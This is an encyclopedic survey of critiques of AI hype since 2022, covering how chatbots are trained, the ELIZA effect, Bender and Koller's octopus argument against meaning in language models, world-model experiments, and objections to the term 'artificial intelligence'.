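# Critiques of AI hype, human-like language and the goal of artificial general intelligence since 2022

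## What critics of AI hype say, who they are, and the terms they use

AI hype is the misrepresentation or exaggeration of what artificial intelligence systems can do. Companies produce much of it while selling software, and researchers, journalists and investors also contribute. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a loose group of linguists, computer scientists, sociologists and cognitive scientists has argued that the industry oversells its products and that this does damage. They say overselling attracts money and trust that the systems have not earned, and lets institutions hand decisions about people's benefits or jobs to software, after which nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

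These critics disagree with each other more than their opponents tend to suppose. Some reject the whole project of AI, while others think that plenty of AI works and want buyers to be able to tell what works from what doesn't.

Most of the argument concerns the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train on text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of the disagreement is over how much the training to predict text explains about an LLM, which depends on what the further training changes.

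### How companies build a chatbot

Engineers begin with pretraining. They gather web pages, books and code, cut the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly published language models, puts a typical run at five to fifty trillion tokens or more. Lambert (2026) adds in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that laboratories collect ten to twenty times as much text as they finally use. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

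This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of political trivia might. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same Llama model with further training, returns a complete sentence naming Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

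That change of manner comes mainly from the next stage, instruction tuning, though the comparison is imperfect because Tülu 3 had also been through later stages. People write prompts with good answers, and engineers train the model to reproduce the answers. The number of examples can be small. Lambert gives figures of about 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe OpenAI reportedly reused for ChatGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024.

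Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the engineers strengthen whatever produced the high-scoring ones. In the version that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, the scores came from human preferences. A worker sees two explanations of the Moon landing for a six-year-old, one about the Apollo program and collecting samples, the other about a special rocket and two astronauts who came home safely, and picks the better one. The engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so equal scores mean 50% and a two-point lead means about 88%. The engineers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started as. OpenAI's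 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the company's workers preferred the answers of a small model tuned this way to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Since 2024, laboratories have put more and more computing power into a form of reinforcement learning that needs no human judge. Software scores the model's output by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. This is relevant to the slogan that a chatbot "just predicts the next word". The model still produces text one token at a time. But pretraining teaches it to predict text that somebody wrote, whereas this method trains it to reach a correct result, even if nobody has ever written the steps that led there.

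The people who tune models have not settled how much tuning adds. In 2022 OpenAI described its tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. Lambert largely agrees about early tuning, but leaves open whether today's far longer reinforcement learning runs draw out abilities the base model already has or teach it new ones.

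An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a code runner or a browser, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. The surrounding software reads part of the model's output as a command, runs it, and puts the result into the next prompt. Developers now train models directly for this. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a single reinforcement learning stage that covers command-line work, office tasks, software engineering and web search alongside mathematics and chat. Training stages have also started to overlap, with tool use now appearing in pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a model first trained on hard reasoning problems without tools did much worse on most agent tests than a Qwen model from Alibaba, although both then had the same agent training. Mixing examples of tool use into pretraining closed much of the gap.

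In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that people on both sides mistake one part of this process for the whole. In his view, those who say "just autocomplete" confuse the objective of pretraining with the behaviour of a finished system, while those who talk of "proto-agents" infer a mind from competence at tasks. He recommends that anyone who describes an ability name the tools and settings involved, which is probably right.

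### Hype, anthropomorphism and the ELIZA effect

The philosopher Adriana Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as the "misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance", a definition that later writers have borrowed. She argues that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as intentions or feelings to things that are not human, is part of hype because giving a system a human trait it lacks exaggerates what it can do. One of her examples is a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 patients' questions. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic and fewer than 5% of the physicians'. Placani objects that empathy involves recognising and sharing what another person feels, so a finding about ChatGPT's text had been taken as a claim about ChatGPT itself.

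The argument assumes that the system lacks the trait. That assumption is fairly safe for shared feeling, but less safe for words like "plans" or "solves", where people can check performance and a flat denial can be as careless as an exaggerated claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what a system observably does from the capacities people infer from it. It also distinguishes anthropomorphism, which observers do, from anthropomorphic design, where a company gives its product a name, a voice or the word "I".

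The standard example is ELIZA, a program published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, that turned typed statements into questions. If the user wrote "I am" followed by any words, a rule could return "How long have you been" followed by the same words. The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?", and when no rule applied the program replied "please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who reflects a patient's statements back. The role suited the program because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

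Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people who tried his chatbot, ELIZA, were very hard to convince that it was not human. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked to try it one day and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. A decade later, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. People's tendency to read understanding into a program's fluent text is now called the ELIZA effect.

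The secretary's story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In Weizenbaum's own 1967 account, quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, she knew perfectly well that she was talking to a machine, and a person may want to keep a diary private without thinking that the diary understands. Stronger evidence comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, which reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had explained how the program worked.

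It is debatable whether the lesson applies to language models. Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who point out that the illusion wears off quickly with ELIZA but not with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply strengthen the effect. Both could be right, and how long an impression lasts does not settle whether it is accurate.

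### The critics and where they part ways

The best-known group of critics formed around a paper and two departures from Google. In 2020 Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with her student Angelina McMillan-Major and with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's team on AI ethics. The paper warned against ever larger language models and gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff. She set conditions for agreeing, and her employment ended in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she had searched her work correspondence for evidence of how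 the company had treated Gebru, and accused her of breaking its security rules. The paper came out that March, listing Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had also worked at Google, became director of research. Bender, Gebru and Hanna object to AI as a project as well as to the way companies sell it. In May 2025 GeekWire quoted Bender saying "I don't think AI is a thing". She accepts that some kinds of automation can be useful and wants people to judge them case by case, asking what a tool automates, whose labour went into it and how it was tested. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code, does not meet these criteria in her view. The closest she came to naming an acceptable use was writing dialogue for minor characters in video games, and even there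 she worried about bigoted lines. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching and research.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a narrower aim. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) tries to separate products that work from those that do not and cannot work as advertised, which presupposes that some do. They also offer criteria for what counts as AI, which Bender (2026) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that declines to define the term: whether the task takes a person effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged from data or came directly from a programmer, and whether the system acts with some autonomy. Bender contrasts their approach with that of Ali Alkhatib, who regards AI as an ideological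 project that moves authority away from individuals. If a welfare office bought a fraud detector that turned out to be accurate, it would have passed an important test for Narayanan and Kapoor, but Alkhatib would still want to know what say the claimants had lost.

Mitchell, who now works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in 2025 with Borhane Blili-Hamelin and other co-authors that AI researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their guiding goal and choose more specific ones. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Bender draws on their work to distinguish meanings of "general" that researchers tend to conflate, such as the modest, testable ability to work on data outside the training set and the ambition to build a learner as flexible as a human being.

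The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest criticise what they and their colleagues call "makeism", the belief that researchers can rebuild human thought in a computer and that doing so would explain it. They hold that a theory of a mental ability has to describe something a mind could compute in practice, and that computer models can help test whether it does. But they object to confusing the model with the mind, and they would like to reclaim AI for science on those terms. Bender sympathises but doubts that anyone can, given how much corporate marketing depends on claims to equal or exceed human performance.

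Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has spent years pointing out errors in neural networks. Reporters often quote him beside Bender, but he wants AI to succeed, and thinks language models will not be enough without methods that handle explicit rules and symbols. He has also called the brain a biological computer, a view that Bender's article cites as part of the problem. His scepticism is about what AI can do, so the performance of new systems can support or undermine it, whereas much of what Bender and Gebru object to, such as the treatment of workers who label data, would remain even if the systems worked perfectly.

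The disputes have changed with the technology. The 2021 paper reached mostly specialists, but ChatGPT gave its argument a mass audience and a much larger target. In March 2023 Bender and her co-authors answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and by then they were arguing against both the companies and those who feared catastrophe. *AI Snake Oil* appeared in 2024. In 2025 Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con*, and Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view of AI as a normal technology that spreads gradually, as electricity did. That year Bender also debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand, in an event documented in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. The 2026 entries in Bender's press list, *Media*, cover topics including machine consciousness and her own university, which revised a proposed AI minor after criticism over ethics.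 Critics have also begun to argue among themselves about vocabulary. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, a fellow critic says he gave up the parrot metaphor because it draws many objections each time, and reports Bender's displeasure.

Bender and Hanna also host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, whose name plays on a television series in which the cast heckles bad films. They read out and criticize corporate posts, news stories and policy papers, then close with a round-up called "Fresh AI Hell". The 89th episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 24, 2026), criticized a congressional bill, an Anthropic post about AI that helps to build AI, and people described in the episode notes as "'AI safety' grifters". The hosts call their method "ridicule as praxis". Bender argues that laughter gets listeners into the habit of refusing claims they have no duty to accept. That habit is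 useful against a confident salesman, but ridicule doesn't show whether a claim is false, because a true claim can sound just as silly.

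## The argument that language models produce text without meaning

Bender's jokes have a serious argument behind them, which she developed with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, two years before ChatGPT appeared. It came out of a long dispute on Twitter in 2018 over whether software could learn what words mean from text alone. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces that dispute to a blog post and a response to it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that software could not do this, however much text it had. Much of what critics have since written about parrots and text machines rests on that argument.

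### Bender and Koller's premises

Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation in the mathematical sense, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker could use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i when given e. Intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who calls out "Open the window!" wants a particular window open.

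They place conventional meaning, the part that stays constant wherever people use an expression, between the two. A listener starts with the conventional meaning and guesses the intent from the situation and what the speaker probably wants. If a photographer asks a man to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning tells him that the phrase refers to a French emperor, but he still has to work out that he should tuck a hand inside his coat.

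The argument then goes:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A learner cannot pick up a connection from examples that show only one end of it.
3. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
4. So training on such data, in any quantity, cannot teach a model meaning.

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on the second step, but they never state it as a separate premise. Bender put it bluntly to TIME in 2023, saying that anyone who expects a system to learn something that isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

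The argument also rests partly on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard a live speaker but not when they heard a recording. Infants seem to need someone who is paying attention to the same thing as they are. This is decent evidence about infants, who hear a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on, but much weaker evidence of a limit on all possible learners.

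### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands, where they find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and use them to message each other over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot see either island, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. He also notices which words appear in similar contexts. But he has never seen what the words stand for, so if shown a coconut and a rope, he could not tell which word referred to which object.

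One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, posing as B. Small talk goes well, since it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's suggestions. O cannot try them out because he has no idea what they refer to. He remembers that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she finds meaning in the reply herself.

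Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if she survived. Bender and Koller typed a version of her plea into a demonstration of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour. The claim that O does not know what A is talking about is hard to deny. The prediction that his ignorance will sooner or later show in what he writes has held up poorly for language models. Current chatbots give sensible answers about bears and sticks, helped by an enormous amount of human writing about both, whereas O had only the messages of two people. Bender and Koller thought more text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and O would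 have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a learner that extracts general rules does not need to memorise every pair.

Bender later set a similar thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand. A reader who knows no Thai has unlimited time there and every book in Thai, but no pictures or translations. Most people feel they would never learn what the words mean, though they might get very good at guessing which word comes next.

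### The parrot passage, clause by clause

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to text that the public might read. It reproduces an answer from GPT-3 about the leader of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. The answer gives him a year of birth, a seat in parliament and a series of military commands, in the tone of an encyclopedia. A reader takes this as somebody's account of a man's life because people interpret language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and purposes, even when there is none.

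The authors then deny that such text rests on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of what the reader is thinking. The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage line by line in October, as a sympathetic reader who was no longer sure what people took it to claim. He finds some clauses much easier to defend than others.

He largely accepts the claim that language models have no intent. When he writes, he wants to tell somebody something, whereas a chatbot produces text because a user prompted it and a company built it to respond. He thinks any intent behind the text is the company's.

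He accepts, with one qualification, that language models have no world model. A network could be said to have a model of its own closed world, made up of the ways people talk. Some systems can now look up whether a train has left the station, but he doubts that this changes much about meaning, since the timetable reaches the model as more text. But a passenger checking her phone also reads the timetable as text. She differs from the model because she has been on trains, so the difference probably doesn't lie in where the latest update comes from.

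Salvaggio finds the clause about the reader hardest to accept, because an industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The reward model used in tuning is a model of readers in general, though it need not represent what the current user is thinking.

Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text cannot be grounded because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Read literally, this is false, since much of the web is people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio, who compares the model to a dog that can go to church but cannot be Catholic, takes them to mean that the data preserve the words but not the intent behind them.

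*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* famously describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but no reference to meaning. *Stochastic* is a term from statistics, which *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains with a starting hand in Texas hold 'em, where nobody can predict one deal but many deals settle into a known distribution. The word fits because software does pick each token according to probabilities. "Haphazardly" fits worse, because a model that gives 99% of the probability to the right next token is not behaving haphazardly in any ordinary sense.

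In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose a test for distinguishing real communicative intent from text that software merely steers towards a topic or style. They ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. By this test the chatbot's advice would count as showing communicative intent, but nobody would conclude that the chatbot had acquired intentions. Accountability is therefore a poor indicator of meaning, though it matters a great deal to people who rely on the text.

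### Text extruders and bullshit

Bender and Hanna later came to prefer "synthetic text extruding machine". To extrude is to push material through a shaped opening, as factories do with pasta. The phrase drops the comparison to a parrot, which is a living animal that wants things. In her January 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender classifies language models as "synthetic media generating machines", along with software that makes images and video. The newer names accurately describe the origin of the text but not its quality.

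In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, apply Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. Hard bullshit, in their terms, involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. They conclude that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether one is willing to credit the program with intentions. They object to calling its errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, when the same process produces both the errors and the correct answers.

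The charge of indifference to truth fits pretraining well, since pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting a true sentence and a false one. It fits later training less well, because when software scores answers to mathematics problems by whether they are right, training is no longer indifferent to truth, at least in mathematics. The charge is strongest in areas such as biography and legal advice, where there is no automatic check.

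### What the premises leave out

Some researchers reject the claim that meaning has to reach outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), start from conceptual-role theories, which hold that a word gets its meaning from how its concept relates to other concepts. Someone who grasps how "checkmate" relates to kings, threats and legal moves has grasped nearly all of its meaning, though there is no object to point at. On this view, a network whose internal states stand in the right relations to each other has captured a good part of meaning. Bender and Koller had anticipated this objection, replying that relations among forms amount to a deeper kind of syntax and that an account which stops there ignores what people use language for. No experiment will settle a dispute over a definition, but the conceptual-role view clearly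 explains words like "checkmate" better than words for physical objects like "coconut".

Other philosophers who criticize the argument accept that words refer to things but deny that each user has to supply the link. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), ask whether a model's words might refer in the same way, through the history of the words it trained on. If so, O's failure to pick out a coconut would show that he knows very little about coconuts, but not that his word "coconut" refers to nothing.

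The premise that training data hold only form is no longer true of the leading systems. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accepted that text combined with photographs, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded, could teach some meaning. Of models that go on to train on tasks with labelled relations between texts, they wrote, "Our arguments do not apply to such scenarios". In one of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and unconnected photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But developers now train models on pictures together with text about them.

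Reinforcement learning takes current models further from those the argument describes. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. They chose this test, which they called "ridiculous", to show that the data lacked what the task required. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also holds unit tests, short pieces of code that state the result a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, provided that a developer equipped it to identify and interpret them. Laboratories now do something close to this on a huge scale, by running a model's code and rewarding what passes. The argument therefore has little force against current systems when it comes to Java, but running code does not help a model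 learn what grief means or what a bereaved customer intends.

### Experiments on internal models

Researchers can test the remaining claim, that form alone carries too little information. Bender and Koller themselves describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into words, and a projection loses information but rarely all of it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small GPT-type network on the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They gave it each game only as a list of squares in the order of play, with no board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, it proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

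They then asked whether the network's internal numbers recorded the position on the board. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the internal numbers until the probe read a slightly different board. If the network relied on those numbers, its predicted next moves should have fit the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 by the same measure when the researchers left the numbers alone. The network had learned to compute the state of the board from training only on sequences of moves.

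Othello is tiny and completely regular, but cities are not. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map reconstructed from those directions contained streets that do not exist, some running over other streets. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the team's tests, a network trained on random Othello games recovered the game's structure, but one trained on championship games did not, perhaps because experts visit a narrower range of positions.

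Evidence from 2025 is similarly mixed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits well, then trained it further to output the force on each planet. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated internal features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

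The denial of "any model of the world" was therefore wrong as a general claim about what training on sequences can produce. Networks can build internal models, which may be exact for a board game but include many nonexistent flyovers for a city, and good predictions do not show which kind a given network has. None of these experiments bears on communicative intent, because a network can track an Othello board without intending to communicate anything.

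### What would follow about ability

Even if the argument is sound and no language model ever means anything, this implies very little about what a model can do. Whether a translation is accurate depends on the two texts, and whether a program works depends on what it does when run. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step is correct even if whatever wrote it meant nothing by it.

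Bender and Koller partly conceded this in 2020. They noted that researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples, and that if these became as good as ordinary systems, the result would "seem [to] contradict our conclusion". They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. That position is coherent, but if someone takes it every time a system succeeds, no success can count against their claim about meaning, and they can no longer use that claim to predict failure. Bender told a student audience in 2024 that correct output is correct "just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She was treating a claim about meaning as though it settled whether the output is reliable. The journalist Kelsey Piper has made a similar but broader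 complaint about the critics.

The argument does bear on trust. When a pharmacist says that two drugs are safe together, the patient believes it partly because the pharmacist means it and would answer for a mistake. Text from a model reads as though somebody had given that assurance. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The Hebrew was fluent, and its readers took it to be what he had meant. Better systems make such errors less often, but their sentences still have no speaker who means them, so a reader needs another reason to believe them.

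### What critics mean by the phrase in 2026

The 2021 passage is about language models in the strict sense of systems trained to predict strings. Bender soon applied the idea to products that had undergone much further training. UCLA Library (2023) announced a lecture in which she would argue that ChatGPT and all other language models are "nothing more than ungrounded text synthesis machines". Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, contrasted language models with older chatbots, which handled a fixed list of requests, so users were fairly clear about what they could do. In 2026 she has also answered what she regards as misconceptions about the phrase "stochastic parrot", including in a June interview with Gwendolyn Rak of IEEE Spectrum, which is on Bender's press list under a headline about setting the record straight.

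This year her co-author Margaret Mitchell published a piece titled, according to the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, "AI is not a stochastic parrot". Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter, warns that there is more to the piece than its headline. The headline is easy to reconcile with the 2021 definition, since a product such as ChatGPT adds tuning, search and code tools to a model that predicts text. It is harder to reconcile with the way many people on both sides now use the phrase.

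Salvaggio had tried to extend the metaphor by proposing "stochastic flocks" for agents. He saw vindication in an Anthropic executive's diagram of boxes, all labelled "Claude", regulating each other. He argued that stacking models compounds technical failures and makes it harder to say who is responsible. He has since had second thoughts about the flock metaphor, though he still defends the 2021 paper. He has a small reservation about its words "without any reference to meaning", because by some definitions in media studies, meaning is exactly what these systems draw on. He also insists that serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless. Bender has not taken this as support. She asked him what he thought the models could do that the 2021 paper had denied, and he answered that they generate text, code or images that sometimes give people what they asked for.

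Defenders of AI often apply the phrase to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in December 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender took up this comparison in her February 2026 lecture, and had already answered it in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. She said that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them, and that reducing a person to observable output devalues being human. This works as a reply to Altman, who had offered no evidence about people, but it does not help in deciding what a model's output is worth.

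Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, think two groups of critics have misdiagnosed the problem: those who use the parrot metaphor to counter hype, and those who drop their criticism when the models improve. Ray and Guest would keep the metaphor but use it precisely, to specify what people give up when they delegate thinking to a statistical system. They also ask what kind of "working" is going on and who bears the burden of it, with particular attention to work that women have usually done. A school could accept every result from the Othello and Dallas studies and still have to answer these questions about its pupils' essays.

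## The objection to "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term

The term "AI" covers both language models and software that works quite differently. In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender lists some of what people call AI: programs that calculate the shape a protein will fold into, programs that play chess or Go, translation and transcription software, recommendation systems, software that matches photographs of the same person, and the text and image generators behind chatbots. Her list also includes systems that can supposedly tell from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal.

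Bender regards the shared name as part of the sales pitch, because it makes a mixed collection of products look like one technology that can learn flexibly. One product can then benefit from another's reputation. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, earned its reputation by predicting protein structures that biologists could check. A police chief who has read that "AI" solved protein folding may look more kindly on an "AI" that sorts faces, though nobody has shown that a face contains the information such a product would need. Bender herself traces the borrowed credit to chatbots, whose fluent conversation impresses people, and argues that the label lets salespeople "borrow the effect of the parlour trick across diverse technologies".

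Albania's government had a chatbot, Diella, that gave citizens access to public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. The ability to help someone find the right service is very little evidence that a program can judge bids for a road, and the appointment would have sounded stranger if everyone had called Diella a help-desk program instead of artificial intelligence.

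Bender cites figures showing that 64% of the money invested in American startups in the first half of 2025 went to AI companies. These figures reflect investors' enthusiasm for the label or the technology, but don't separate the two. She doesn't cite an experiment in which people trusted a face classifier more after reading about proteins.

### The 1955 proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding application, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted to work on programming languages, artificial neurons, how much computation a problem requires, and machines that improve themselves. Bender says the term was marketing even then. In her account, McCarthy needed a name that would cover unrelated projects, appeal to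 the funder and set the group apart from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback led by Norbert Wiener.

The proposal relied on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Bender objects that the word "conjecture" spared the group from having to support the claim. The word was also accurate, since nobody had tested the claim, and advertisers rarely describe their claims that way. The name "artificial intelligence" once helped to raise money, but that doesn't show that it misleads people now.

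American funders cut back after a critical report on machine translation in 1966, and British funders did the same after the Lighthill report of 1973. Researchers kept working on translation, image processing and theorem proving, often without calling it AI, so they evidently didn't need the name to do the work. The cuts also show that a shared name can spread blame as well as credit, which is one reason a researcher with a working product might want to avoid it.

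### Proposals to drop or replace the name

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". In *Artifice and Intelligence*, its director, Emily Tucker (2022), argued that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". She drew on interviews about predictive algorithms by the FrameWorks Institute, a communications research group. Interviewees understood that an algorithm needs "good data" but did not seem to realise that somebody had built the algorithm, and they tended to think of its forecasts as divination. Tucker believes that this deference suits companies with products to sell and governments that want to watch people.

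The center adopted four rules. Its staff would say as specifically as possible what a technology is and how it works, admit what corporate or government secrecy keeps them from knowing, name the companies responsible, and attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology itself. For example, they would write that states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program, Rekognition, to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, rather than that states use AI to do so. A claimant who is wrongly rejected then knows which companies to ask about, and a reporter knows which program to investigate. The first three rules require a few extra words and are hard to fault, but the fourth is harder to apply to current language models.

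Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, made a similar point with a joke in 2019. He proposed renaming AI "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. Creative Good, a newsletter, quotes the questions he asked about it, including whether SALAMI will have emotions and whether a person could fall in love with one. On an Italian mailing list, Giacomo (2019) replied that "learning" was still too human a word for software, bugs included. He offered another expansion of the acronym, "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences". Bender and Hanna recommend SALAMI in *The AI Con*, along with "mathy maths". The acronym works well on questions about feelings, but it makes "SALAMI designed a protein" sound just as absurd, even though AI systems have now designed proteins.

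In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman (2023) asks the more basic question of how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even as they argue fiercely about it. Critics who debate whether "it" is dangerous have already accepted that there is an "it", and she argues that treating the category as settled helps to attract further investment. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes her explanation that the term works through "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", since people who are unsure what it refers to assume that somebody else knows. Downes also admires her definition of "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. This definition is useful for discussing the present boom, but it excludes the chess programs and hand-written rules that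 were called AI for decades.

Other writers would rather change how people picture the technology. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier called his 2023 New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I." David Gunkel's *AI is not intelligent* quotes him calling the term "misleading—maybe even a little dangerous". Lanier wants people to see a language model as a form of collaboration among everyone whose writing went into it. He also wants developers to trace and credit the contributions that mattered most to a given output.

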